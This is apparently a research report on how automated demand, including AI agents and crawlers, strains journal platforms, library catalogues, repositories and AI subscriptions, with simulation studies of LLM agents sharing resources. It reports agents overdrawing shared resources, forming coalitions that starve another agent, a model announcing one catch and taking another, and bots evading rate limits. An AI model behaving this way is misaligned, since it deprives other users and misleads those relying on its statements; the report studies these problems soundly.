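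Factiva restricted downloads at UBC in 2025 after several sessions of more than 10,000 articles each, a hundred times the licensed number. From 23 October to 18 December, UBC's users could download only one article at a time. This was much milder than a suspension, since someone who wanted a single article would hardly notice. But a student who needed 100 newspaper reports for a thesis chapter, as the licence permits, had to download them one by one.

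Five days after UBC's restriction ended, AAAS, which publishes *Science*, reported a large number of downloads from Okayama University in Japan and blocked the network address behind them. In *Notice on Mass Downloading*, Okayama University Libraries (2025) asked readers to download only what they were reading at the time, because a publisher could treat collecting papers for later as mass downloading. Literature reviews usually start with collecting papers to read later, so the advice rules out that step for both people and agents.

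Okayama's notice warns that browser functions can cause mass downloads without the user's knowledge. Kyoto University's *Regarding Bulk Access to Electronic Resources* describes frequent cases in which reference managers fetched articles in the background or browsers loaded the links on a page before anyone clicked them. Washington University Libraries' *Responsible Electronic Resource Use* tells readers not to use the "Find Full Text" feature of the reference manager EndNote, because vendors treat it as excessive downloading and block the address.

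People can also cause a block without any automation. In one of Kyoto's cases, a researcher close to a deadline split the downloading among colleagues in the laboratory, a manual form of fan-out. Another researcher opened abstracts one after another to search them for keywords, and publishers' software may count even an abstract as a download. In a third case, books fell on a professor's keyboard while she was away from her desk and held down a key, which sent repeated requests to the journal's website. Kyoto says such accidents had happened several times.

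### Has an AI agent caused a lockout?

There seems to be no documented case of an AI agent using up a university's journal access. Harvard's script and the incidents in Kyoto's leaflet predate language-model agents by many years. UBC and Okayama said they were investigating, but neither has publicly named the software responsible.

The closest documented use of agents caused no reported trouble. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI tools could find 102 known articles about a weather pattern called the Spanish plume. Two of the tools, Codex and Claude Code, were coding agents that can work through a browser with the user's logins. Each agent ran the same search twice, once without a university login and once after a researcher had signed in to the University of Manchester's subscriptions. Codex found 42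 of the articles without the login and 82 with it, while Claude Code found 15 without it and 79 with it.

Al Kalbani and colleagues mention no suspension, but this is weak evidence that agents are safe for a campus's journal access. The target was only 102 articles, each agent ran once under each condition, and the paper does not report how fast the agents sent requests. The experiment is better evidence of why researchers will connect agents to university accounts. Subscription access improved the results so much that Al Kalbani and colleagues recommend searching with it.

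The login also let the agents into websites that had blocked them. The American Meteorological Society's site, for example, had blocked Claude Code's automated requests even for articles that are free to read. Controls that stop an anonymous agent may therefore let the same agent through when it has a campus login, and the university then suffers if the agent downloads too much.

Until recently, many research agents were unlikely to cause a lockout because they had no journal subscriptions to use. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system that relies entirely on open-access papers, as other research agents do. The system may therefore miss about half of the relevant literature. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) adds that major publishers block automated downloads or severely limit their rate.

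An agent may have caused a lockout that nobody traced to it. A publisher's monitoring software records addresses, times and numbers of downloads, and a script written by an agent leaves the same record as one written by a student. A library would learn that an agent was involved only if the user told it. The lack of a documented case is therefore weak evidence that agents rarely contribute to these blocks.

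### Per-user limits at the proxy

The proxy records each reader's login, so the university can block one account before a publisher blocks the whole campus. Duke University Libraries temporarily block anyone who downloads more than 500 megabytes of licensed material within 30 minutes. Drexel University Libraries' *Why was my access suspended for systematic or excessive downloads?* describes software that detects unusually heavy downloading. At Sydney, people who repeatedly exceed the limits don't get their access back automatically, and the library gives the risk of a block on the whole university as the reason.

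With a limit like Duke's, the student would lose her access and the hospital doctor would keep hers. But the limit might take effect too late. If an article takes 2 megabytes, the twelve sub-agents would reach 500 megabytes after 250 articles, in about three and a half minutes. By then they would have made ten times the 25 accesses that led to a block at Kyoto.

A slower agent might never reach Duke's limit. One sub-agent that fetches an article every 10 seconds downloads 360 megabytes in half an hour, so Duke's rule would let it run all night. It would still exceed Kyoto's limit of 25 accesses in five minutes. Duke's limit can also block someone doing nothing unusual, such as a historian downloading a few large scanned volumes. Counting articles as well as megabytes at the proxy would better match what publishers monitor, though the staff who run it would still have to guess each publisher's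 threshold.

The proxy can only limit traffic that passes through it. If campus computers connect directly to the publisher, an agent running on one of them bypasses the limit. A university can prevent this by sending campus traffic through the proxy too, but then everyone who reads journals at work needs an extra login.

### Text-mining APIs

Several large publishers offer an API for researchers who need thousands of articles. Each researcher receives a key, so the publisher can tell that person's downloads from ordinary reading on campus. Elsevier says in its *Text and data mining FAQs* that it may deactivate any key if it considers the use abusive or a threat to the stability of its systems. Deactivating one key should leave other readers at the university unaffected.

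Publishers' limits on download speed vary widely. In May 2026, Elsevier's *API Key Settings* listed a limit of 10 articles a second, with a weekly quota of 50,000 for ordinary keys and none for text-mining keys. Springer Nature, in *Text and data mining at Springer Nature*, asks researchers to keep to one request a second on its website and allows 150 a minute through its API. Wiley's *Text and Data Mining* page limits users to both three articles a second and 60 requests in 10 minutes.

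The last column below shows how long downloading the student's 5,000 papers would take if they all came from one publisher and each needed one request.

| Route | Limit | Time for 5,000 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Elsevier API, ordinary key | 10 a second, 50,000 a week | 8 minutes |
| Elsevier API, text-mining key | 10 a second, no weekly quota | 8 minutes |
| Springer Nature API | 150 a minute | 33 minutes |
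| Springer Nature website | 1 a second | 83 minutes |
| Wiley API | 3 a second and 60 in 10 minutes | 14 hours |

Wiley allows 60 requests every ten minutes, so a program that sends three a second reaches the limit in 20 seconds. Wiley therefore advises waiting 10 seconds between requests, which is the rate at which each sub-agent in the invented case works. If all twelve sub-agents shared one key, each would have to slow down to one article every two minutes.

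At the permitted 10 articles a second, an agent with an ordinary Elsevier key uses up its quota in 83 minutes, and Elsevier resets quotas only every seven days. According to Elsevier's support page *What are the quotas and throttling rates for the Research Products APIs?*, users can read the quota, the amount left and the reset time in the API's response headers. An agent's software can use these figures to spread its requests over the week, but a journal website with a secret threshold provides no comparable figures.

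The main drawback of this route is the preparation it takes. According to the University of Zurich's library guide *Text und Data Mining*, at least one publisher asks for a description of the project and its planned scope before it approves access. In 2025, *Publisher resources*, from Australia's national research agency CSIRO, listed no API for Taylor & Francis. Springer Nature grants mining rights only for non-commercial research. A review of soil bacteria might draw on a dozen publishers, and a student who starts an agent before bed is unlikely to have an API key for each. If the agent has a browser with her campus login, it will probably download the articles from the publishers' websites instead.

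### Licence terms on AI agents

Even a slow agent may break a university's rules. UC Davis Library's *Electronic Resources Use Policy* lists AI agents, robots and scraping among the kinds of automated downloading that can lead a provider to block a user or the entire campus. Duke University Libraries prohibit bulk downloading by "robots or intelligent agents" at any speed. University of Arizona Libraries use nearly the same words and warn that the user may lose access immediately.

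Other terms restrict what can be done with an article after it is downloaded. This affects agents because many send the text to a language model on another company's servers. In October 2025, Karafit's guide for Kenyon College listed a term from the database company EBSCO that prohibits using its databases "in combination with an artificial intelligence tool". American University Library says in *May I upload library electronic resources into an AI tool or LLM?* that its licence restrictions apply even to AI products the university pays for, including Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity's Comet browser.

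*Unfair licensing practices* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2025) describes what may be the broadest clause on record, which prohibits readers from using any browser with integrated or connected AI functions. Under a literal reading, a student breaks the clause by opening one article in such a browser, even if she never uses the AI features.

Some terms have become more permissive. The University of Fribourg's *Restrictions on the use of electronic resources with artificial intelligence tools* lists agreements with Elsevier and Wiley that let university members use licensed articles with closed versions of AI tools, and articles under the most permissive open licence (CC-BY) with any tool. CCC (2026), an American organisation that licenses copyrighted works for many publishers, announced that its annual licence for universities would include internal AI use from 1 July 2026. These terms cover whether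 staff may put an article into an AI tool, but they don't raise the number of articles that a publisher's website will serve before it blocks the campus.

Publishers can also enforce a limit on download speed much more easily than a ban on AI, because their software can count downloads but can't easily detect whether someone later gives a file to a model. An agent that fetches ten papers in an hour and sends them to a model in breach of the licence will probably go unnoticed. The laboratory colleagues at Kyoto downloaded their articles by hand, yet the whole university lost access as a result.

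### The case against vague limits

Researchers and librarians object that publishers' restrictions block lawful work as well as abuse. The University of California (2024) complained that publishers increasingly offer licences that forbid text mining with AI or charge extra for it. The university considers such research fair use under American copyright law. In *Restricting Innovation* (2024), Authors Alliance, which represents authors who want their work widely read, examined a clause from a commercial publisher and argued that it would obstruct research that publishers had never objected to before.

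In the European Union, Article 3 of the 2019 copyright directive lets research organisations mine texts to which they have lawful access. Kluwer Copyright Blog finds that this covers many of the uses that contracts prohibit. But the contracts still leave library users unsure what they may do, particularly when foreign law governs them. Librarians also told the blog that publishers had begun to insist on clauses against text mining as well as AI.

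*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) argues that paywalls slowed research when only people read papers, but that they entirely exclude papers from research done by agents that cannot get past them. It concludes that work presented as public knowledge should be readable by everyone and everything that does research. In the Manchester experiment, both agents missed more than half of the articles without a login, which supports the claim about paywalls. But open access for all may not be necessary, because the same agents found more than three-quarters of the articles through an ordinary university subscription.

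Petersen acknowledged in 2007 that researchers need large collections of text for mining and that vendors need to protect their intellectual property. Keeping the blocking threshold secret also makes it harder for a script to stay just under it. If a publisher announced that it blocks anyone who makes more than 25 requests in five minutes, a script could make 25 requests every five minutes and collect 7,200 articles a day.

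A daily quota alongside the announced rate would prevent that, as Wiley's two limits do over shorter periods. Server capacity seems a poor reason for keeping limits secret, at least at the largest publishers. At 10 articles a second, an Elsevier text-mining key could fetch 864,000 a day, whereas a publisher that Kyoto doesn't name objected to about 450 accesses in two and a half hours. Publishers probably set low thresholds on their websites more to prevent copying than to keep the service running.

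The operator's remedies from the previous section would work for the student's agent if the publisher published its download limit. Her research tool could slow its sub-agents to any speed the publisher chose, but its developers can't build in a limit they don't know. Publishers can already announce a limit to software through standard headers on their websites, which Crossref, the non-profit that registers identifiers for scholarly articles, defines in *Text and data mining for members*. The headers can state the limit per minute, hour or day, and text-mining tools can read them and adjust their speed before the publisher has any reason to block the tools.

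## Where has automated demand already degraded service for other users?

Automated demand has interrupted library catalogues, repositories of research papers and at least one research API, and it has led AI companies to tighten the limits on their subscriptions. Libraries can show that readers lost service, but they rarely know who sent the requests, and they mostly blame crawlers that collect text to train AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that agents strained its systems, but it seems not to have published how much service its other customers lost.

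### A library catalogue in North Carolina

In December 2024, shortly before the end of term, the online catalogue at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill began rejecting users with a message that its queue was full. *Library IT vs. the AI bots* (Panitch, 2025) reports that heavy use normally means about 100 simultaneous searches, but the logs at the time showed 500 or more. Students, teaching staff and librarians lost access intermittently, although the catalogue never went down completely.

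Many of the searches also took unusually long to answer. Readers can narrow a search with filters, such as language or publication date, and a person might apply up to six. In *Mitigating Aggressive Crawler Traffic in the Age of Generative AI*, library staff Casden, Romani and colleagues (2025) counted 140,104 requests with 15 or more filters on 4 December alone, nearly half as many as in all of November.

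Slow searches use up a catalogue's capacity for simultaneous searches, just as slow queries use up the connections in a pool. If 100 searches are normally in progress and each starts to take five times as long, 500 will be in progress even though searches arrive at the same rate.

The staff couldn't stop the traffic by limiting requests from each network address. The 648,861 requests on 4 December came from 22,861 addresses, an average of 28 each. When the staff blocked addresses that sent 80 requests in five minutes, and later those that sent 60, the requests soon resumed at a slightly slower pace. The addresses belonged to home internet providers, so Casden and colleagues suspected a residential proxy network, a service that sends its customers' requests through many household connections.

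More server capacity didn't help either, because the bots used up whatever the staff added. Other libraries that could rent extra cloud servers eventually reported similar trouble and worried about the bills.

On 5 December, the library began to ban addresses that sent searches with too many filters, with a threshold between 8 and 12. Requests fell from 3.6 million in the week before to about 673,000 in the week after. The ban worked for nearly a month, until the bots began using fewer filters. The traffic later came mostly from China, and when the library briefly blocked the whole country, it moved to Brazil almost immediately. The most effective remedy was an automatic browser check, which the library applied to filtered searches from off campus.

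An agent working for one person is unlikely to have caused all this traffic. Readers searched for "Finnish" together with "music" 15 times in November, but the catalogue received 11,329 such searches on 4 December. The bots also spent days fetching the same records by different routes. An agent can get stuck in a loop, but its requests wouldn't normally come from thousands of household connections.

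Panitch reports a consensus among library IT staff that the bots were collecting text to train language models. Casden and colleagues think the timing strongly suggests a connection with AI training, but say they cannot definitively attribute the traffic to any organisation or purpose. They had more evidence about an earlier wave, in spring 2024, because some requests carried the names of AI companies' crawlers, such as Anthropic's ClaudeBot.

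The sudden move of requests from China to Brazil suggests that one or a few operators controlled most of the later traffic. If so, the incident was monopolisation in the narrow sense, though probably by a crawler rather than an AI agent.

### How common is the disruption?

A repository is a website where a university or other institution provides free copies of research. *The impact of AI bots and crawlers on open repositories* (Shearer and Walk, 2025) reports an April 2025 survey of members of the Confederation of Open Access Repositories (COAR). The survey received 66 responses, two-thirds of them from Europe, Canada and the United States. More than 90% of the respondents had encountered aggressive bots, often several times a week, according to Amell (2025), and the bots had slowed their services or taken them offline.

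In the same month, the GLAM-E Lab, a joint project of the University of Exeter and New York University, surveyed galleries, libraries, archives and museums. *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* (Weinberg, 2025) reports that 39 of the 43 respondents had seen a recent increase in traffic. Of these, 27 attributed it to bots collecting AI training data, and another seven thought such bots might be contributing.

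These percentages probably overstate how common the problem is. An institution whose website has just crashed has more reason to answer a survey about bots, and Weinberg acknowledges that his results almost certainly reflect a strong bias of this kind. In the extreme case, if 1,000 institutions had received his survey and only 39 had a problem, all 39 might have replied along with four others. The surveys are still good evidence that the problem extends well beyond North Carolina.

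These reports are weaker evidence about what caused the degraded service. Few of Weinberg's respondents were tracking bots before the traffic overwhelmed their websites, so most had little earlier data to compare it with. Knowledgespeak's *COAR forms task force to address disruptive AI Bots in repositories* accurately describes the crawlers as "often assumed to be AI bots".

Defences against bots cut off some readers, much as a whole campus loses access when a publisher blocks its address. Shearer and Walk found that these defences impede both individual readers and harmless software. Repositories need some of that software because people find their papers mainly through search engines and other indexing services, according to UKSG's *Mitigating the impact of AI bots*. For example, Amell reports that the Internet Archive can no longer save pages from MIT Press, an open-access publisher, because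 the publisher's bot protection blocks it.

North Carolina's defences seem to have done much less harm. In five months, the library received only one report of a problem with the limit on filters. However, it exempted readers on campus, and a reader abroad who couldn't get into the catalogue may have given up without reporting it.

### arXiv's overloaded API

arXiv is a free website where researchers post papers, often before peer review, and programs can search it through an API. In May 2026, Maltzan (2026), in *Quick Update on API Usage and Rate Limits*, told developers that API use was very high and that arXiv would delay any increase in rate limits while it improved the stability of its servers. It was also trying to reduce 503 errors, which a server returns when it is temporarily unable to handle a request.

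Programs that received the errors had to retry their requests or go without a response. Developers who wanted a higher limit had to wait, even if they had always kept to their existing limit. Maltzan gave no figures for either group.

He didn't name a cause, and the developers who replied could only guess. One presumed that the heavy users were AI companies and suggested charging them. Another wrote that everybody was now using agents and that arXiv should offer an interface designed for them. The second guess is plausible, because research agents without journal subscriptions depend on open-access papers and are therefore likely to use an API like arXiv's, but the notice contains no evidence for it.

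### Do any figures separate agents from crawlers?

There seem to be no published figures from 2026 on how much of the load on repositories comes from agents. In June 2026, the European open-science organisation OpenAIRE announced a working group that would spend the year collecting evidence from repositories, with recommendations expected in the last quarter. The announcement, *Addressing the Impact of AI Bots on Repositories*, gives no figures for AI traffic of any kind.

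Administrators in Texas were equally unsure that month who was behind the traffic. Lauland (2026) writes "We don't know" in *Battlesbots for Repositories*, a set of notes for a discussion among them. Some of the supposed bots are people who run scripts or open many browser tabs. The repository at Texas A&M University had at one point crashed every night, and administrators found traffic patterns much harder to see than in 2025.

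The distinction also blurs when people use AI to write their scripts. Amell quotes James MacGregor of the Canadian Research Knowledge Network, who worries that people who can't program can now easily produce a script that crawls a website, but have no way of checking that it behaves responsibly. A badly written script can have a large effect on a website. In 2023, a bot trying to copy the Internet Archive's scanned text in bulk briefly interrupted access to the Archive worldwide. The Archive didn't link the bot to an AI organisation.

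A repository's log, like a publisher's, doesn't show whether a person or an agent wrote the script, so administrators could tell the two apart only if agents identified themselves. Lauland writes in the notes that it doesn't matter who the bots are, only how they behave. This is reasonable when the goal is to keep a server running, but administrators' records may never show how much agents contribute as a result.

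### Why an agent breaks a flat subscription

AI companies can tell much more easily which customers run agents, because subscribers have to log in. Many subscribers pay a flat monthly price, but the cost of serving them depends on how much they use the model.

Suppose a plan costs $20 a month and each hour of use costs the provider 40 cents. Someone who uses the model for 30 hours a month costs the provider $12, which leaves it $8. Another subscriber runs an agent for ten hours every night, or 300 hours a month. That costs the provider $120, so it loses $100, as much as it makes on twelve or thirteen ordinary subscribers. If the agent keeps five sub-agents running all night, the cost rises to $600.

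However, a provider can lose money on an agent without other subscribers getting worse service. An agent that ran only at night, on otherwise idle processors, might take nothing from them. They would get less if it was still running when they started work, or if the provider tightened everyone's limits to recover its costs.

In March 2026, Anthropic made subscribers' session allowances run out faster during busy hours, from 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays, but left their weekly limits unchanged (PiunikaWeb, 2026). According to an Anthropic employee, about 7% of users would reach limits they wouldn't have reached before, but only about 2% of subscribers on the most expensive plan would notice a real difference.

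### Anthropic's restriction of April 2026

About a week later, on 4 April, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their plans to run OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for agents that work continuously. In an email to customers, which firloop posted on the forum Hacker News in *Tell HN*, Anthropic said that such tools "put an outsized strain on our systems" and that it had to give priority to customers who used its own core products. The restriction applied to OpenClaw first and was to cover all third-party harnesses (programs that run a model in a loop and connect it to tools).

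Subscribers could still run these programs with Claude if they paid for what they used, and Anthropic offered them a one-time credit worth a month's subscription. Boris Cherny, who announced the change for Anthropic, gave a similar reason in Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026): "Our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools." Neither statement quantifies the strain or describes how it affected other customers.

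A third-party agent may cost Anthropic more to serve than one of its own, even if both handle the same number of tokens. On each turn, an agent typically sends the model the whole conversation so far. If the beginning hasn't changed since the last turn, the provider can reuse its earlier work on that part. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic designed its own tools, including Claude Code, to maximize this reuse. An agent that keeps changing the start of the conversation forces the provider to repeat that work.

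In May, Anthropic announced that subscribers could use outside agents again, but with a separate monthly credit. According to The Decoder, the credit would be $20 to $200, depending on the plan, and would be spent at full API prices from 15 June. Anthropic paused the change on that date. According to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026), use through third-party apps still counted against the ordinary subscription limits, so OpenClaw's users were again drawing on the allowance that the April email had closed to them.

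### Session and weekly caps

Anthropic also limits every subscriber's usage, whichever program they run. Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* describes a $100 plan with a limit for each five-hour session, a weekly limit, and a separate weekly limit for its Fable model. Anthropic reserves the right to add limits to manage capacity and "ensure fair access to all users".

Google has used similar caps in its coding tool Antigravity. In the developer forum thread *[Ultra] Why is “No weekly rate limit” no longer true?*, subscribers to the Ultra plan complained that they had to wait two days to use Claude models, although Google had promised a new allowance every five hours and no weekly limit. One of them later reported that Google had changed the plan's description to "Highest weekly rate limits".

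A five-hour cap does little to restrain an agent that runs continuously. Such an agent can use all 33 full five-hour windows in a week, while someone who works with the model during office hours might use ten. The weekly cap removes most of that difference. In firloop's thread, one subscriber estimated that using up a single window took about 10% of the weekly allowance, and another had just seen it take 20%. By those estimates, an agent that starts at 9 a.m. on Monday and uses up every window would exhaust its weekly allowance between 10 a.m. on Tuesday and 11 a.m. on Wednesday.

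According to ccclub's unofficial guide, *Claude Code limits, explained*, Anthropic removed the five-hour cap from Ultra, the plan above Max, on 1 November 2026 but kept the weekly limits. This suggests that Anthropic relies more on the weekly limits to control its heaviest users.

An agent can sometimes keep running after it reaches a cap if its owner pays, so it can still take up processor time in a busy hour. Anthropic lets subscribers turn on usage credits, which allow them to continue at API prices until they reach a spending limit or run out of money.

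Higher prices do deter some users. In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead*, an analyst who had run an assistant under a flat Max plan found that it cost $25 to $50 a day, or $750 to $1,500 a month, once Anthropic charged for actual use. The analyst considered that monthly cost unacceptable.

Charging for use can also create a shared quota inside the customer's own organisation, where employees may draw on one budget. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) cites a report that ServiceNow and Uber had used up their full-year AI budgets by mid-May. Axios doesn't say whether any employees lost access as a result.

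### How concentrated is the use?

Some subscribers believe that other people's agents are crowding them out. In firloop's thread, one accused heavy users of "ruining it for everyone", and another claimed that someone with OpenClaw could use six to eight times as much as an ordinary subscriber. These claims are anecdotal, and subscribers can see that the service is slow or that their allowance has shrunk, but not who caused it.

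In a July 2025 announcement quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic estimated that its new weekly limits would affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. The company said that some people were running Claude Code around the clock, and that one subscriber on a $200 plan had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage". Even $20,000 would equal 100 monthly payments on that plan.

This shows that a few people use far more than they pay for, but not how much of the total capacity they take. If 5% of subscribers each use 20 times as much as an ordinary subscriber, together they take just over half of the total. If they each use three times as much, they take about 14%. Anthropic's estimate is compatible with both cases, but agents would be a serious problem for other subscribers in the first and a minor one in the second.

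The 7% figure from March 2026 comes closest to a count of people who lost service. It isn't clear how many of them were running agents, so some who reached the new limits may have caused the shortage.

### Do agents cause the shortage, or do providers?

Critics argue that providers created the shortage by selling subscriptions too cheaply and buying too few processors. The Decoder calls Claude's subscription limits "heavily subsidized" compared with API prices, and The Next Web (2026) describes the arrangement that ended in April as a quiet subsidy. People will use more of a service if the company sells it for less than it costs to provide.

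Capacity also differs between companies. Axios reported in May 2026 that Anthropic had been struggling to maintain enough computing power, partly because it was the first choice of the programmers who use agents most. Meanwhile, OpenAI was offering new business customers two free months of Codex. This suggests that OpenAI had spare capacity, since the offer could attract Anthropic's heaviest users.

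Anthropic also raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50% from 13 May, less than six weeks after the restriction on OpenClaw (*Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion*, 2026). Perhaps new processors had arrived, or the old limits had been lower than necessary. Either way, the caps depended on what Anthropic chose to buy and sell as well as on how many agents people ran.

A commenter in firloop's thread objected that every plan already had session and weekly limits, which Anthropic could have lowered for everyone if subscribers were using too much. The commenter argued that by excluding only outside programs, Anthropic favoured its own, which can also run for hours without supervision. TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026) reports that OpenClaw's founders similarly accused Anthropic of locking out open source.

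Another commenter replied that Anthropic had set the limits assuming most people would rarely reach them. This is a good reason to treat heavy users differently, but it applies equally to someone who runs Claude Code all night. The extra cost of serving outside agents is a better reason to single them out, although Anthropic hasn't said how large that cost is.

The restriction was probably about prices as well as capacity. It applied at all hours, whereas the March limits were based on processor time being scarce only on weekday mornings. If Anthropic had been concerned only about the busy hours, it could have excluded OpenClaw during those hours and let it run at night.

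Too little capacity is a much weaker explanation for what happened to the libraries. An AI company can charge agents for their usage and spend the money on more processors, but North Carolina's library earned nothing from the bots, which soon used up any capacity it added. In Texas, administrators asked whether buying more servers subsidised the technology companies that were copying their collections.

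## Do language-model agents hold back when a resource is shared?

Language-model agents sometimes hold back when a resource is shared, but not reliably. In experiments, they do best when they know the limit, can talk to one another and need less than the resource can supply. When they need more, they usually ask for too much, even when this leaves them short later. All of this evidence comes from simulations, and in most of them the agents knew how large the resource was, whereas an agent on a journal platform may not know that a limit exists.

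### Five agents and a lake

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) had five agents, all running the same model, share a simulated lake that held 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chose how much to catch. The agents then saw one another's catches and could discuss them. The remaining fish doubled at the end of the month, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than five tons were left, the fish died out. The simulation, called GovSim, lasted up to 12 months.

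The agents could catch 50 tons a month indefinitely, because the remaining 50 would double back to 100. Each agent would get 10 tons a month, or 120 over the year. If they emptied the lake in the first month, they would get an average of 20 tons each and nothing afterwards. Even a selfish agent therefore had a reason to hold back, as long as the others did too.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 then-current models on the lake and on two mathematically equivalent resources, a pasture and a river, running each model five times per resource. Most models used up the resource within two months. GPT-4o did best, preserving the resource for the full year in eight of its 15 runs, compared with seven for Claude 3 Opus and six for GPT-4-turbo.

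Many of these failures look more like poor forecasting than greed. When researchers asked the models individually how much to catch, the models chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Average survival increased by four months when the researchers added a sentence giving the agents the current limit and warning that the resource would shrink if everyone exceeded it. Conversation also helped. The four most successful models overused the resource by 22% when the agents couldn't talk.

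Cooperation was also easily disrupted. In one test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine before a fifth joined that had been told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the average catch per agent almost halved. In some runs, though, the others persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

Agents don't always do what they say in these conversations. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) describes a game in which three agents announce their catches in advance and can safely take up to nine fish in total from a lake. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it would catch no fish, then took five, reasoning that the others had caught nothing and the lake could sustain it. In another round it said it would catch two but took none because it feared the total would exceed the limit. In both rounds, any agent that relied on the announcement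 would have planned for the wrong catch.

### Newer models in similar games

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishing test with three runs per set-up. They confirmed that large models could preserve the lake, while small ones failed unless they received the warning about everyone exceeding the limit. They also mixed DeepSeek-V3 with a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, and found that DeepSeek-V3 could lead it to behave more sustainably. Such influence would matter on a real service, where users run many different models, but it depends on the agents being able to communicate with each other.

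In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight models from 2025 and 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3, on a harder version of the fishing game. Each of the five agents needed seven units of fish a round, and any agent that fell short and had no savings was out of the game permanently. Each condition had 40 runs, five per model.

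In the easiest condition, the lake could supply 50 units a round and the agents needed 35. The fishery lasted all 12 rounds in 72.5% of runs, but it lasted without any agent starving in only 52.5%. In the hardest condition, the lake shrank until it could supply only 28 units. The fishery then lasted in 20% of runs, and at least one agent starved in each of those. Binding laws that the agents wrote and voted on seemed to help when fish were plentiful, but not when they were scarce.

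The 72.5% isn't directly comparable with GPT-4o's 53.3%, because a fixed need of seven units gives an agent an obvious place to stop. A research agent has such a stopping point when asked to find ten good papers, but not when asked to find every paper.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents hold back when they can't talk to each other. Four copies of one model acted as households that drew electricity from a shared reserve at night. Each had instructions to keep its own power on and couldn't see what the others took. The researchers kept the households' demand constant and varied how fast the reserve refilled. They ran the test with GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3.

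All three models preserved the reserve as long as demand didn't exceed its maximum refill rate. When demand was 10% or 20% above that rate, all three drew the reserve down, leaving themselves less electricity in later rounds. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even self-interested agents would have preserved the reserve if they had valued each round only 5% less than the one before.

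The size of the requests suggests that, on average, the agents asked for almost exactly what they needed. When demand was 1.2 times the maximum refill rate, requests over the first 12 rounds averaged 1.21 times that rate, although the figure ranged from 1.04 for one model to 1.48 for another. An agent that does this preserves the reserve when its needs are low and drains it when they are high, without holding back in either case. The doctoral student's research agent would likewise take 5,000 papers because its task calls for 5,000.

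### Three agents in a queue for one processor

The agents in Huang and colleagues' study of monopolisation could also decide who went next. Three agents, A, B and C, needed the same graphics processor for identical jobs. Each job had a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage, and the processor ran one stage at a time without interruption. It cost $30 an hour for the first 20 hours and $150 an hour for the next 24. Each agent began with $180, just enough for a first stage at the low price, and earned $500 for completing that stage. Each agent was told to finish both stages as cheaply as possible.

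The queue began in the order A, B, C, and an agent that finished a stage went to the back. It could also use a "guarantee" to move one other agent to the front. A used this power after its first stage in four of six trials, and it always chose C. In some logs, A described C as an ally, while in others it reasoned that moving C would unsettle its competitors without hurting its own position. C moved A to the front in four trials and B in two.

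When the guarantee was free, the processor tended to run A, C, A, C, so A and C finished their jobs and B didn't. When the guarantee cost $80, A and C cooperated only briefly, and the order became A, C, A, with B and then C still waiting. Huang and colleagues report fewer monopolisation failures at that price.

Under the study's parameters, if nobody uses the guarantee, the three first stages take 18 of the 20 cheap hours. A second stage doesn't fit into the remaining two hours, and at the higher price it costs $600, which is more than any agent has. The table compares this case with the two orders from the experiment and with one that A and B could have arranged.

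| Order of stages | Cheap hours used | Jobs finished | What B completes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantee: A, B, C | 18 | none | its first stage |
| Free guarantee: A, C, A, C | 20 | A's and C's | nothing |
| $80 guarantee: A, C, A | 16 | A's | nothing |
| Possible alternative: A, B, A, B | 20 | A's and B's | its whole job |

Two complete jobs take 20 hours, and the cheap hours can fit at most two. The coalition of A and C was therefore as efficient as possible if only finished jobs count. It starved B but completed two jobs, while the plain queue would have completed none.

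B was still worse off than in the plain queue, where it would have finished its first stage and earned $500. If a first stage is useful by itself, the plain queue may be the better arrangement, because it completes three first stages instead of two. Equal treatment and efficiency conflict here because the capacity comes in blocks. Three equal shares of 20 hours are 6 hours and 40 minutes each, which isn't enough for anyone's job.

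But another agent could have missed out instead of B with no loss of efficiency. A and B could have finished their jobs in the same 20 hours, with only two guarantees instead of three, because B was already second in the queue. The agents could also have drawn lots to decide which of them missed out, which would have given each a two-in-three chance of finishing without reducing the number of finished jobs.

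A's failure to choose B is also weaker evidence of exclusion than it sounds. B was next in line after A's first stage, so moving B to the front would have had no effect. A gave this as its reason.

The $80 fee helped less than the drop in monopolisation failures suggests. After A, C and then A again have run, four cheap hours remain, but B's first stage needs six. At the higher price that stage costs $900 and B has only $180, so B completes nothing with or without the fee. C's second stage would fit into the four hours, but B is ahead of it. Huang and colleagues count a monopolisation failure only if the successful agents use all 20 cheap hours. A and C used 16, so the fee prevented a monopolisation failure only by leaving four hours idle and C's job unfinished.

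The experiment shows that agents can form a coalition without being told to, but not how often they would do so on a real service. It had only six trials, and Huang and colleagues' analysis gives no count of failures at each price. The budgets also meant that no agent could finish its job unless somebody changed the order.

### Five agents on one server

In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, on what they call "competitive resource overreach", no coalition forms and every agent can lose. Five agents, which produce images, text, video, code and speech, share a server with 20 units of computing power. In each of five rounds, an agent asks for between two and eight units. If the requests total 20 or less, every agent gets what it asked for. If they add up to a larger total $X$, an agent that asked for $x$ gets

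$$x\left(\frac{20}{X}\right)^2.$$

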